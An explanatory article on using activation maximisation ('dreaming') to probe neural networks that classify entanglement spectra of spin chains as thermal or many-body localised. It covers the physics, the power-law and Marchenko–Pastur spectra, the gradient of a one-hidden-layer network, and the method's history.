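# Activation maximisation ("dreaming") for neural networks that classify many-body localisation

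## What is many-body localisation, and what does the network classify?

Activation maximisation is a way of inspecting a trained neural network. The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser changes the input step by step until a chosen unit or output responds strongly, and the researcher then examines the resulting input. People who work with images often call the method dreaming. Schindler, Regnault and Neupert (2017) applied it to quantum physics in *Probing many-body localization with neural networks*. They trained a small network to classify quantum states as thermal or many-body localised, optimised inputs towards each answer, and concluded that the network had learned a power law that localised states obey. Judging that conclusion takes some physics, because each input is a list of numbers that describes entanglement, not a picture that anyone can recognise.

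### A chain of spins in a random field

The system is a row of N quantum spins, each of which can point up, point down, or be in a superposition of the two. Its Hamiltonian, the operator that fixes the possible energies and drives the motion, is

H = J Σ S_r · S_{r+1} + Σ h_r S_r^z

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring sites. It lets an up spin and a down spin in a pair swap places, so a disturbance can travel along the chain. The second sum gives each site its own magnetic field h_r along the z direction, a random number between −h̄ and h̄. The coupling J is the unit of energy and equals 1. The disorder strength is h̄ (most later papers write W), and one draw of all the fields is called a disorder realisation.

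A chain of N spins has 2^N independent states. The Hamiltonian conserves the total spin along z, so one can work only with states that have equal numbers of up and down spins, but for N = 16 that still leaves 12,870 states. Exact calculations are therefore limited to short chains. *Many-body localization* (Zakrzewski, 2026) puts the limit for studies of the energy spectrum at 26 spins, which weakens all the arguments below about infinite chains.

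### Thermalisation and its failure

The chain has no surrounding heat bath, so it is not obvious that it can reach equilibrium. *Artificial Neural Networks as a Probe of Many-Body Localization in Novel Topologies* (Beetar, 2022) gives the usual answer, which is that any small part of the chain has the rest as its heat bath. The whole chain keeps the information about its starting state, but that information spreads out until no local measurement can recover it.

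The eigenstate thermalisation hypothesis, ETH for short, makes this precise. Write the starting state as a sum of energy eigenstates with coefficients c_m, and let A_mm be the average value of some local quantity A, say the spin on one site, in eigenstate m. Over a long time the oscillating terms cancel and the average of A becomes

Ā = Σ |c_m|² A_mm

Only the coefficients depend on the starting state. If A_mm hardly differs between eigenstates of nearly the same energy, the coefficients drop out, and any starting state with a narrow spread of energies ends at the thermal value. The hypothesis is that generic interacting systems behave this way. If so, a single eigenstate already looks thermal to a local observer, so it makes sense for a network to classify individual eigenstates as thermal or not.

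Strong disorder disrupts this. In 1958 Philip Anderson found that a single quantum particle in a random potential can fail to diffuse. Many-body localisation is the corresponding failure in a system of interacting particles or spins. On the standard account, a localised chain has a full set of conserved quantities, each roughly the z-spin of one site with small contributions from other sites that decay exponentially with distance. Because these quantities cannot change, each site retains some information about its initial state. Zakrzewski describes an experiment in which a Munich group observed this effect directly. The group loaded atoms into every second site of an optical lattice and tracked the difference between the populations of odd and even sites. That difference goes to zero in a thermalising system, but with a sufficiently strong irregular potential it levelled off at a nonzero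 value for as long as the experiment ran.

The papers label the weak-disorder regime ETH and the strong-disorder regime MBL. A transition region lies between them, where one eigenstate may look thermal while the next one in energy looks localised.

### From two spins to the entanglement spectrum

To describe how one part of the chain depends on the rest, we divide the chain into a left part A and a right part B. If the whole chain is in the state |Ψ⟩, the reduced density matrix of A is ρ_A = Tr_B |Ψ⟩⟨Ψ|, where Tr_B sums over the basis states of B. This matrix contains everything that measurements on A alone can reveal. Its eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … are never negative and add up to 1.

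A two-spin example shows what the eigenvalues mean. In the state "left up, right down", the left spin has a definite state of its own. This is a product state, with λ = 1, 0. In an equal superposition of "left up, right down" and "left down, right up", only the pair has a definite state, and the left spin measured alone is equally likely to be up or down. The eigenvalues are then λ = 1/2, 1/2, which corresponds to the largest entanglement two spins can have.

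The Hamiltonian above produces both cases and everything between them. For N = 2, call the difference between the two fields δ = h_1 − h_2. Diagonalising a two-by-two matrix gives, for the two eigenstates with one spin up and one down,

λ_1 = ½ (1 + |δ| / √(1 + δ²)),  λ_2 = 1 − λ_1

If the two fields are equal, the coupling mixes the two arrangements evenly. With a large difference between the fields, swapping the spins changes the energy too much for the coupling to mix the arrangements strongly, so each eigenstate stays close to one of them.

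| Field difference δ | λ_1, λ_2 | −ln λ_1, −ln λ_2 | λ_1 − λ_2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4/3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.11, 2.30 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| very large | 1, 0 | 0, ∞ | 1 | 0 |

Schindler and colleagues take their labelled examples from h̄ = 0.25 and h̄ = 12. In the two-spin chain at h̄ = 0.25, the fields can differ by at most 0.5, so λ_1 never exceeds 0.72. At h̄ = 12, the average difference is 8, which gives λ_1 ≈ 0.996. Two spins are far too few to thermalise, but the same competition between coupling and field occurs in the long chain.

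The third column of the table is the entanglement spectrum, the list of values −ln λ_k ordered from smallest to largest. The network classifies this list. With N_A spins in part A, there are up to 2^{N_A} values. The logarithm is used because the eigenvalues λ_k span many orders of magnitude. Small eigenvalues become large entries, and an eigenvalue of zero becomes an infinite entry, which causes problems in finite-precision arithmetic. How fast the eigenvalues fall with k differs between the regimes. In the localised regime, they fall roughly as a power of k.

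### The diagnostics physicists built by hand

Several quantities already distinguish weak disorder from strong without a neural network, and they are the benchmark for the network's results.

The Schmidt gap is λ_1 − λ_2. It is near 0 for thermal states, where many eigenvalues share the weight, and near 1 for strongly localised ones, where a single eigenvalue has almost all of it.

The entanglement entropy S = −Σ λ_k ln λ_k summarises the list in one number. In thermal eigenstates, S grows in proportion to the number of spins in part A (a volume law) and comes close to the value for a random state. In localised eigenstates, S stays roughly constant as A grows (an area law), because only spins near the cut are entangled across it. S varies most from one eigenstate to the next where thermal-looking and localised-looking states coexist, so a peak in its standard deviation also marks the transition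 region.

The gap ratio r is calculated from the energy levels alone, without using entanglement. It is the smaller of two successive gaps between neighbouring levels divided by the larger, averaged over many levels. In the thermal regime, eigenstates of similar energy overlap and their levels repel each other, so r averages about 0.530, as it does for large random symmetric matrices. In the localised regime, two states next to each other in energy usually differ in spins far apart along the chain and barely influence each other. Their levels are therefore distributed like independent random points, and r averages about 0.386. The network never receives the energies, so r can serve as an outside check on its answers, and Schindler and colleagues use it this way.

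### Regimes of finite chains

All these quantities change smoothly in any chain short enough to simulate. Specialists disagree about whether the change becomes a sharp transition in an infinitely long chain, with a stable localised phase beyond it. In *Many-Body Localization in the Age of Classical Computing*, Sierant, Lewenstein and colleagues (2024) distinguish a localised *phase* from a localised *regime*, which earlier papers often conflated. In a localised phase, some local quantity fails to reach its thermal value even in the limit of infinite time and length. In a localised regime, finite chains fail to thermalise over the times one can follow. Calculations and experiments both find the regime. Most physicists also took the phase for granted until 2019, when Šuntajs and co-workers argued that the same numerical data fit a chain that thermalises at any disorder strength, but ever more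 slowly as the disorder grows.

The boundary between the thermal and localised regimes, as measured by r, depends on chain length, with longer chains staying thermal up to stronger disorder. *Facets of Many Body Localization* (Pawlik, Prodius and colleagues, 2026) points to two trends in such data that cannot both continue. The disorder strength at which r first leaves its thermal value rises in proportion to chain length, while the point where the curves of r against disorder strength for different lengths cross shifts more and more slowly. If both trends were extrapolated, they would meet at a disorder strength near 5 and a length of about 50 spins, which is well beyond what exact methods can reach.

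Estimates of the critical disorder have changed too. An early style of analysis gives 3.7, but its exponent violates a general bound for transitions of this kind, which is a good reason to distrust the estimate. Zakrzewski quotes an extrapolation to about 5.5 and says the problem remains open for infinite chains. Vanoni, Long and Chandran (2026) also see no consensus in *Resonance Proliferation Across Localization Transitions*, and report that analyses of the avalanche instability put the threshold at 20 or above. An avalanche starts where the random fields happen to be weak over a whole stretch of a very long chain. That stretch thermalises, acts as a heat bath for its neighbours, and grows as they join it. Vanoni and colleagues think resonances are a more plausible cause of the drift in short chains. Resonances are pairs of many-spin arrangements so close in energy that even a tiny coupling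 mixes them.

Mathematical work has not settled the matter either. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) notes that the best-known construction of a localised chain, by John Imbrie, relies on an assumption about how close together energy levels can be, and that showing that many-body localisation exists has "proven difficult". *Many-body Localization and Poisson statistics in the Quantum Sun model* (2025) studies a simplified model of a thermal spot coupled to localised spins and finds no avalanche when the coupling falls off fast enough with distance. This supports the stability of localisation if the model captures how real chains behave, which is disputed.

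The classifier's "MBL" examples have a disorder strength of 12, which is above the estimates of 3.7 and 5.5 but below the one of 20. The label therefore describes how chains of 16 or 18 spins behave, and nobody can say with confidence whether it also describes a phase of matter. The network's output cannot settle this, because the network has only been given short chains.

### The network

A neural network of the kind used here is a formula with many adjustable numbers. The input x is the list of entanglement-spectrum values. Each unit j in the single hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result by zero:

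g_j = max(0, Σ_k V_jk x_k + a_j)

The replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without some such bend the whole network would collapse into one linear formula. A second set of weights and biases combines the hidden values into two scores, z_ETH and z_MBL, the logits. The softmax function turns them into two positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_MBL = e^{z_MBL} / (e^{z_ETH} + e^{z_MBL}) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(z_MBL − z_ETH)})

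(Schindler and colleagues write the exponents with a minus sign, which is equivalent to reversing the sign of the last layer's weights and biases.) The value p_MBL is the network's confidence that the spectrum belongs to a localised state. The second form shows that it depends only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9, and one of 4.6 gives 0.99. The definition does not guarantee that nine in ten spectra with a confidence of 0.9 are localised.

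A network with only one hidden unit can classify the two-spin states above. Suppose the unit computes x_2 − x_1, which equals ln(λ_1/λ_2), and the logit difference is twice that value minus 2. The network then assigns MBL a confidence of 0.12 for the state with λ = 0.5, 0.5 and 0.92 for the state with λ = 0.9, 0.1.

In practice no one picks the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and lowers a cost, the cross-entropy, which for each labelled example is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. An example that gets 0.9 for the right class adds 0.11 to the cost, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes weigh most. Gradient descent computes how the cost would respond to a small change in every weight and bias, then moves each a little way in the direction that lowers it:

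new weight = old weight − step size × (∂Cost / ∂weight)

Training consists of thousands of such steps, each on a small random batch of examples. Dreaming later uses the same kind of derivative, but with respect to x.

A low cost on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will classify new examples correctly, because it may have learned only the peculiarities of its data. Neupert, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Lecture Notes*, compare such a network to a polynomial of degree 9 drawn through 10 points, which fits the points perfectly but gives almost no information about what lies between them. Researchers therefore set some labelled examples aside and test the trained network on those.

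### Right answers for an unknown reason

Schindler and colleagues' network classified every spectrum correctly on such a test. But the labelled examples come only from the two extremes, where thermal and localised states differ in many ways at once, so this result does not settle whether the network has learned the difference between them. A threshold on λ_1 would also separate the examples, as would a threshold on the entropy or on how steeply the spectrum rises over its first few entries.

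The 2017 paper contains a clear case of this. It compares two versions of the network, one trained with an extra term in the cost function that favours confident answers on unlabelled spectra from intermediate disorder, and one trained without it. Both versions classified spectra at the extremes of disorder perfectly, but in the transition region the version without the extra term put the change from thermal to localised at markedly stronger disorder. The paper notes that the test examples could not be used to choose between them. It prefers the version that agreed with the gap ratio r, which is sensible but depends on already having a trusted diagnostic.

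What the network relies on matters when it is applied to a model that has no labelled examples. For a new model, one may not know any disorder strength that is safely thermal or safely localised, and so cannot produce them. In *Neural Networks as Universal Probes of Many-Body Localization in Quantum Graphs*, Beetar, Murugan and Rosa (2021) trained a similar classifier on the ordinary chain and then applied it, without further training, to spins connected in other patterns, such as a star in which one central spin couples to all the rest. As one would expect, the thermal region extended to stronger disorder when there were more connections. But for the star at very weak disorder, the classifier was uncertain in patches. Beetar and colleagues traced these patches to energy levels that coincide exactly, for which the individual eigenstates, and therefore their entanglement spectra, are not well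 defined.

In that instance the physicists could see what had gone wrong. They believe the transfer works elsewhere because the network has learned the difference between the near-random eigenstates of any thermal system and the model-dependent eigenstates of a localised system. If so, the classifier should work on many other models. If the network instead relies on, say, the typical size of the first few entries in a chain of 12 spins, it may fail on the next model without any patch of uncertainty to reveal the failure. Accuracy on the original chain would be the same in both cases.

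## What shape do entanglement spectra have in each regime?

To interpret a dreamed spectrum, we need to know what real spectra look like. Physicists worked this out without neural networks. Serbyn, Michailidis and colleagues derived the power law for localised states from the conserved quantities described above and tested it on simulated chains in *Power-Law Entanglement Spectrum in Many-Body Localized Phases* (2016).

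### From conserved spins to a power law

The conserved quantities of a localised chain are like slightly smeared spins that point definitely up or down in every eigenstate. If we cut the chain in two, each half has its own set. Under strong disorder, the coupling across the cut has little effect, so an eigenstate of the whole chain is nearly a product of one eigenstate of the left half and one of the right half. If we label both of these "all up", the coupling adds small amounts of other arrangements, in which some spins near the cut have flipped.

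Serbyn and colleagues assume that the typical amplitude of an arrangement of flipped spins falls as e^(−κr), where r is the distance from the cut to the farthest flipped spin and κ is the inverse of a localisation length. A disturbance that reaches r_L sites to the left of the cut and r_R sites to the right then has an amplitude of about a^(r_L + r_R), where a = e^(−κ), times a random number of order one.

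It is tempting to square a^r and conclude that the eigenvalues fall as a^(2r). That overestimates them, and a single spin on each side of the cut is enough to show why. The four amplitudes form a matrix, with rows for the left spin and columns for the right one:

C = [ 1, αa ; βa, δa² ]

Here α, β and δ are the random numbers of order one. The density-matrix eigenvalues λ_1 and λ_2 are the eigenvalues of CC†, so their product is the squared determinant of C, which is a⁴(δ − αβ)². Since λ_1 is close to 1, λ_2 must be about a⁴(δ − αβ)². The factor in brackets has a simple meaning. If δ equalled αβ, the second row would be a multiple of the first and the two spins would not be entangled at all. Most of the second row is in fact such a copy, and only the remainder counts. Serbyn and colleagues remove the copies one distance at a time, by making each row orthogonal to the earlier ones, and find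 the same suppression throughout:

λ ∝ a^(4r) = e^(−4κr)

The remaining step is to count. For a disturbance to reach exactly r, the spin at distance r must flip, while the r − 1 spins closer to the cut can point either way. That gives 2^(r−1) eigenvalues at each r, and 2^r in total up to distance r, including the undisturbed state. The last eigenvalue in block r therefore has rank k = 2^r, or r = ln k / ln 2. Substituting this gives

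λ_k ∝ e^(−4κ ln k / ln 2) = k^(−γ),  γ = 4κ / ln 2

So the power law comes from two exponentials. The eigenvalues shrink exponentially with distance, but the number of them grows exponentially too.

The exponent in this formula differs between versions of *Universal Power-Law Entanglement Spectrum in Many-Body Localized Phases*. The first preprint gives 4/(κ ln 2), which wrongly puts κ in the denominator. The accepted version gives 4κ/ln 2, as derived here, but its introduction still describes the exponent as proportional to the localisation length, when it should be inversely proportional. The numerical results agree with the corrected formula, since the measured exponent rises as stronger disorder shortens the localisation length.

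For κ = 0.7 the exponent is about 4.04, so each doubling of k adds 4κ = 2.8 to −ln λ_k and makes the eigenvalue about 16 times smaller. The eigenvalues must add up to 1, which fixes the first row.

| Rank k | Distance r | ln k | λ_k | −ln λ_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.926 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.056 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.0034 | 5.68 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.08 | 0.0002 | 8.48 |

In this example, the first four eigenvalues have 99.7% of the weight. The others hardly affect the entropy, but they correspond to the largest entries in the network's input.

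Strictly, the derivation gives a staircase, with ranks 3 and 4 on one step and ranks 5 to 8 on the next. The smooth power law is an idealisation that connects the ends of the steps. The derivation also assumes that κ is much larger than 1, so that a is small. The table uses κ = 0.7, which gives a = 0.5, so it illustrates the arithmetic, but the approximation is not very reliable at that value.

### How well the law holds in simulated chains

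Serbyn and colleagues used the same random-field chain as above, apart from an overall factor of 2 in the energy, so their disorder strength W is equivalent to h̄. They calculated eigenstates near the middle of the energy range. For 10 to 14 spins they diagonalised the full Hamiltonian, and for 16 to 20 they used a method that finds only eigenstates near a chosen energy. At each rank they averaged ln λ_k over a few thousand disorder realisations for chains of up to 16 spins, and over a few hundred for chains of 18 and 20.

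At W = 5 the averaged ln λ_k falls linearly with ln k, as the derivation predicts. Fits of γ to the first part of the spectrum, for disorder strengths up to about 6, show that the exponent increases with disorder and, at any given disorder, decreases as the chain gets longer. In a localised phase it should eventually level off at a value set by κ. The value predicted from the estimate κ ≈ 2κ′ + ln 2 matches the fits for the longer chains. Here κ′, taken from earlier work, measures how quickly a chain's sensitivity to a local disturbance falls with its length.

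This estimate implies that if the sensitivity falls at all, κ′ is positive, κ is greater than ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and γ is greater than 4. The worked example is therefore almost exactly at the lower limit. The value of γ at the transition itself is less clear, and Papic (2017) listed it as an open problem in *Quantum integrability and the entanglement spectrum*.

They also studied chains of 30 spins, using an approximate method that kept only 200 eigenvalues at the cut. Because this cap affects the slope, they expected a result close to the exact one for about 14 spins. The 30-spin data therefore extend the test much less than the chain length suggests.

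A straight line is only moderate evidence for the mechanism, since other mechanisms might produce one too. The supplement to the preprint has a more specific check: if the eigenvalues come in blocks, the gap between ln λ_k and ln λ_{k+1} should vary more where one block ends and the next begins. At W = 7 the variance of the gap jumps at k = 2, 4, 8 and 16. The jumps weaken in longer chains or at weaker disorder, so the blocks are clearest where the derivation should work best.

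The law fails in the last block, where r reaches the end of the half-chain. There the logarithms of the eigenvalues are roughly normally distributed. Sorted from largest to smallest, such numbers form a curve that drops ever more steeply towards the end, and this curve fits the data well. The failure affects half of all the eigenvalues, or 128 of 256 for 16 spins cut in the middle, but it looks minor on a plot against ln k because it takes up only the last doubling of k.

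All of these results describe averages, but the network classifies one spectrum at a time, and a single localised spectrum is less regular than the averaged line. Geraedts, Nandkishore and Regnault (2016) found in *Many body localization and thermalization* that localised spectra have a few entries near zero, well separated from the rest, and that the number and position of these entries depend strongly on the disorder realisation. Buijsman, Gritsev and Cheianov (2019) found in *Gumbel statistics for entanglement spectra of many-body localized eigenstates* that, in chains of 14 spins, the spacings between the lowest entries are close to those of independent random numbers.

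Applying the power law to the network's localised training examples is an extrapolation, because their disorder strength is 12, about twice the strongest disorder in the fits of γ. The derivation should become more accurate as κ grows, so there is no particular reason to expect the power law to fail at this disorder strength.

### The nearly flat thermal spectrum

A thermal eigenstate looks much like a random state. To model one, fill the matrix C with independent random numbers from a bell curve and rescale it so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. When the two halves of the chain are the same size and each has n basis states, the scaled eigenvalues y = nλ follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution:

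ρ(y) = (1/2π) √((4 − y)/y),  0 < y ≤ 4

The mean of y is 1, and Pal and Lakshminarayan (2020), in *Probing the randomness of ergodic states*, give 4/n as the typical size of the largest eigenvalue. For comparison with an ordered list, one needs the eigenvalue at each rank. Yang, Chamon and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Component Structure in the Entanglement Spectrum of Highly Excited States*, obtain it by integrating the density:

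k/n = 1 − (2/π) [u√(1 − u²) + arcsin u],  u = ½√(nλ_k)

Physicists still use this ranked curve as a thermal reference, for instance in *Role of flavor degrees of freedom in quantum simulations of disorder-free localization* (2026).

With 16 spins, n is 256 and the largest eigenvalue is about 0.016. The middle eigenvalue is about 0.0026, only six times smaller. In the localised example with κ = 0.7, the middle eigenvalue is about 300 million times smaller than the largest. This difference makes the extremes of disorder easy to classify.

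The spectra of thermal eigenstates follow the random-state curve closely but not exactly. Yang and colleagues averaged the spectra of 16-spin chains over ten disorder realisations. At a disorder strength of 0.5, the average spectrum was close to the curve, and the entropy was 4.97, compared with 5.05 for a fully random state. Between 1.5 and 3, the largest eigenvalues fell much faster than the curve, while the rest still followed it. At 6, no part of the spectrum followed the curve. Pal and Lakshminarayan found that even at weak disorder there are deviations among the largest eigenvalues, which are the first entries in the network's input.

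Yang and colleagues added a weak sideways field to their chains so that the total z-spin was no longer conserved. The network's training data has no such field, so each spectrum combines several separate lists, one for each possible total spin of part A. The Marchenko–Pastur curve is therefore only a guide to its overall shape.

### Which axes make a power law straight

In terms of the values the network receives, x_k = −ln λ_k, the two kinds of decay are

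power law: x_k = γ ln k + constant
exponential: x_k = αk + constant

A power law is a straight line with slope γ when x_k is plotted against ln k. Plotted against k, it rises steeply and then flattens. A straight line against k means exponential decay.

The distinction matters because some other quantum states have area-law entanglement entropy, as localised states do, but spectra that decay exponentially. These are the ground states of certain exactly solvable ("integrable") chains with an energy gap above the ground state. Peschel, Kaulke and Legeza, in *Density-matrix spectra for integrable models*, calculated the spectrum for one such chain, the Ising chain in a transverse field. In one example, the distinct values of −ln λ were equally spaced at 2.76, apart from one missing level. In the localised example, −ln λ rises by a similar amount, 2.8, only each time k doubles.

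The table compares how far x_k rises above its first value in three cases: the localised example, an exponential with the same first step, and a random state of 16 spins.

| Rank k | Power law | Exponential | Random state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 19.6 | 0.14 |

Equal increases at each doubling indicate a power law. The slope matters as well as the straightness, because the random-state spectrum is so flat at the start that, with a little noise, it could look straight on either pair of axes. Multiplying every λ_k by the same constant only shifts the line up or down, so the test also works when the eigenvalues do not add up to 1, as may happen in a dreamed spectrum.

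The spectra of these ground states are exponential only if each distinct eigenvalue is counted once. Many eigenvalues repeat, and they do so more often further down the list. In *Universal Asymptotic Eigenvalue Distribution of Density Matrices and Corner Transfer Matrices*, Okunishi, Hieida and Akutsu included the repeats and found that far down the list λ_k falls as exp[−c (ln k)²], where c is a constant. This is faster than any power law but slower than an exponential. A plot of ln λ_k against ln k is then a parabola, and a short enough piece of it looks straight, as a power law would. Telling the two apart therefore takes a spectrum that covers many doublings of k, and a chain of 16 spins has only seven before the tail begins.

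## How is an input optimised to excite a trained network?

Dreaming needs almost the same calculation as training. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in a network, works backwards from the output layer by layer, and one more step extends it to the input. Lewis (1988), in *Creation By Refinement*, explained that this always works because an input is equivalent to a weight on an imaginary extra input with a constant value.

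### The procedure

1. Train the network and freeze its weights and biases.
2. Choose a target f(x), a number inside the network or at its output that should become large.
3. Choose a starting input x.
4. Compute the gradient of f with respect to x and take a small step along it: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Restore any constraints that the input has to satisfy.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for a fixed number of steps, or until f hardly rises.
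7. Start again from other inputs and compare the results.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) writes the update in this uphill form. Neupert and colleagues write it downhill instead. They pick a desired output, such as full confidence in one class, and subtract η times the gradient of the distance between the actual and desired outputs.

The target depends on what one wants to know. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the options for image networks: a single neuron, a channel (all the neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the picture), a whole layer, a class logit, or a class probability. The localisation classifier has fewer possible targets: a hidden unit, either logit, the difference between the logits, or the confidence.

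In general f has many local maxima, so the end point depends on the starting input. Lewis saw an advantage over most optimisation problems, because the remaining error shows whether a run is stuck and should be restarted elsewhere. Using many starting inputs also helps to separate the network's contribution from that of the starting input. However, if the starting inputs all resemble each other, a feature common to all the results may have come from them.

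### The gradient of a network with one hidden layer

For the network that classifies entanglement spectra, the gradient fits on one line. Let u_j be the weight of hidden unit j in the MBL logit minus its weight in the ETH logit, and let b be the difference between the two output biases. The logit difference is then

z = z_MBL − z_ETH = Σ_j u_j max(0, Σ_k V_jk x_k + a_j) + b

Call a hidden unit "on" if its weighted sum is positive. A small change dx_k in one entry of the spectrum changes the output of a unit that is on by V_jk dx_k. A unit that is off stays at zero. Adding up the contributions gives

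∂z/∂x_k = Σ_{j on} u_j V_jk

The gradient is thus a weighted sum of the rows of V for the units that are on. Each row has one number for every rank in the spectrum, and each step of the dream adds a combination of these rows to x. The biases a_j matter only because they help determine which units are on.

If the target is a single hidden unit, the gradient is that unit's row of V, or zero if the unit is off. In a network this shallow, dreaming for a hidden unit therefore adds nothing to what can be read directly from V, and if the unit is off at the start, the input does not change. Dreaming for an output is more informative because the set of active units changes along the way. The input moves in a straight line until a unit switches on or off, which changes the direction. Deeper networks multiply several such filtered weight matrices together, so little about the output can be learned from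 their first-layer rows alone.

The two-spin classifier from the first section has a logit difference of 2 max(0, x_2 − x_1) − 2. As a small example, we add a second hidden unit that computes x_2 − 1.2 and contributes three times its value. We start from a state with λ = 0.6, 0.4 and raise z with a step size of 0.1.

| Step | x_1, x_2 | Gradient for the next step | Confidence in MBL | e^(−x_1), e^(−x_2) |
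|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51, 0.92 | −2, 2 | 0.23 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.31, 1.12 | −2, 2 | 0.40 | 0.73, 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.11, 1.32 | −2, 5 | 0.68 | 0.90, 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.09, 1.82 | −2, 5 | 0.98 | 1.09, 0.16 |

The second unit switches on at step 2, and the path changes direction. By step 3 the network's confidence reaches 98%, but the input no longer corresponds to any quantum state, because a density-matrix eigenvalue cannot exceed 1. The eigenvalues already add up to more than 1 after the first step. The gradient doesn't prevent this because the weights don't encode the constraints on a valid spectrum. If we start from λ = 0.5, 0.5, both units are off, so the gradient is zero and the input never changes.

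### Raising a logit compared with lowering the cross-entropy

Instead of raising z, one can lower the cross-entropy between the network's output and the desired label, as Schindler and colleagues did. For the MBL label the cross-entropy is L = −ln p = ln(1 + e^(−z)), where p is the confidence in MBL. Its gradient is

∂L/∂x = −(1 − p) ∂z/∂x

So descent on L moves the input in the same direction as ascent on z, but with each step scaled by 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 when the network's confidence p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the steps get shorter as the confidence rises.

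To see how much this matters, take the simplest case, in which z is a linear function of the input with a weight vector w of length 1, and start at z = 0. Let t be the step size times the number of steps. Raising z directly moves the input by tw, so z = t. Under cross-entropy descent with small steps, z grows at the rate

dz/dt = 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^z)

Multiplying out gives (1 + e^z) dz = dt, and integrating from z = 0 gives

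z + e^z − 1 = t

Because w has length 1, z is also the distance that the input has moved.

| t | Distance when raising z | Distance when lowering the cross-entropy | Confidence in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.57 | 0.99 |

The row t = 20 corresponds to the 200,000 steps of size 0.0001 in the 2017 experiment. By then, the input has moved by 2.9w with the cross-entropy and by 20w with the logit. With the cross-entropy, the movement then grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so reaching a confidence of 0.99 takes about five times as many steps as reaching 0.95.

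A real network is not linear and its gradient does not have length 1, so the table illustrates the mechanism but does not predict a particular dreamed spectrum. If w has length s, the equation becomes z + e^z − 1 = s²t and the input moves a distance z/s. With s = 5 and t = 20, the confidence is 0.998, but the input has moved only 1.24. When the logits are steep, the confidence therefore gets close to 1 while the input is still very near its starting point.

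The cross-entropy therefore acts as a kind of prior. It nearly stops the optimisation once the network is confident, so any features of the starting input that did not matter by then remain. Raising the logit has the opposite problem. A linear function has no maximum, so the input keeps moving away for as long as the optimiser runs, and no input excites the network most unless something bounds the input. Pixel values are bounded, but an entry of an entanglement spectrum has no upper limit, since λ_k can be arbitrarily close to zero.

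Even with bounded inputs, optimisation can excite a target far more than real examples do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a test on a model that predicts brain responses to video. A picture optimised to raise the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, raised it about four times as much as a photograph of a face did.

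Neupert and colleagues use the squared distance between the actual and desired outputs. With two classes, its gradient is −4p(1 − p)² ∂z/∂x. Like the cross-entropy gradient, this vanishes when the network is confidently right, but it also vanishes when the network is confidently wrong. For a spectrum to which the network gives an MBL confidence of 0.001, a squared-error step towards MBL is about 250 times shorter than a cross-entropy step. Runs that start from clearly thermal spectra might therefore progress so slowly that they seem stuck.

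In networks with many classes, researchers usually maximise a class's logit instead of its probability. Olah and colleagues found that logits gave better pictures. The standard explanation is that the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to lower the other classes' logits, and Zhu and Cangelosi choose logits for this reason. Olah and colleagues also mention that the softmax may make optimisation difficult, and do not decide between the two explanations.

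With two classes, the case for maximising a single logit is weaker. The confidence depends only on the logit difference z, so evidence against ETH is evidence for MBL. Training also acts only on this difference. Each example pushes the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, so under plain gradient descent the sum of a hidden unit's two output weights stays at its random initial value. Maximising z_MBL alone would produce a dream that depends partly on these random sums, which maximising z avoids. With the 2017 paper's reversed sign convention, one would have to lower the MBL output instead of raising it.

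### From melodies to photographs

Lewis invented the procedure to create things, and explanation came as a side effect. He wrote thirty melodies of five notes each by hand and labelled each one as well formed or not. The well-formed melodies moved mostly by repetition, steps, thirds and fifths, while the others moved or repeated too much. A network with two hidden layers and about 7,300 weights learned to reproduce the labels to within 0.2. He then fixed the weights, set the target output to "well formed", and used gradient descent to refine random inputs into melodies.

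The synthesised melodies had the preferred intervals, but they did not tend to begin and end on the same note, although most of the well-formed training melodies did. Lewis concluded that the network had not learned this preference. Schindler and colleagues used the same style of inference 29 years later, but Lewis had the advantage of knowing what there was to find, because he had written the rules himself.

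Lewis also described a weakness. A network trained on the exclusive-or relation should answer TRUE for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) and FALSE for (0, 0) and (1, 1). His network answered TRUE along roughly the whole diagonal between the two correct points, although no training example lay between them, so refinement could end anywhere on that line. He proposed adding counterexamples, here the point (0.5, 0.5) with a desired output of 0.5, and in general putting every unwanted creation back into the training set and retraining. In *Shape and Texture Generation by Neural Network Creation Paradigm* (1991), he extended the method to graphics. He argued that it could in theory imitate arbitrary prototypes, but nobody knew how large a network or how much training a given problem would need.

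Image-network researchers usually date the method to 2009, when Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent optimised inputs for the hidden units of deep networks. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did the same for the class scores of a network trained on photographs, with a penalty on large pixel values. The name "dreaming" comes from *Inceptionism*, a 2015 Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, who started from random noise and adjusted it towards a class such as "banana". They reported that this did not work well until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in photographs.

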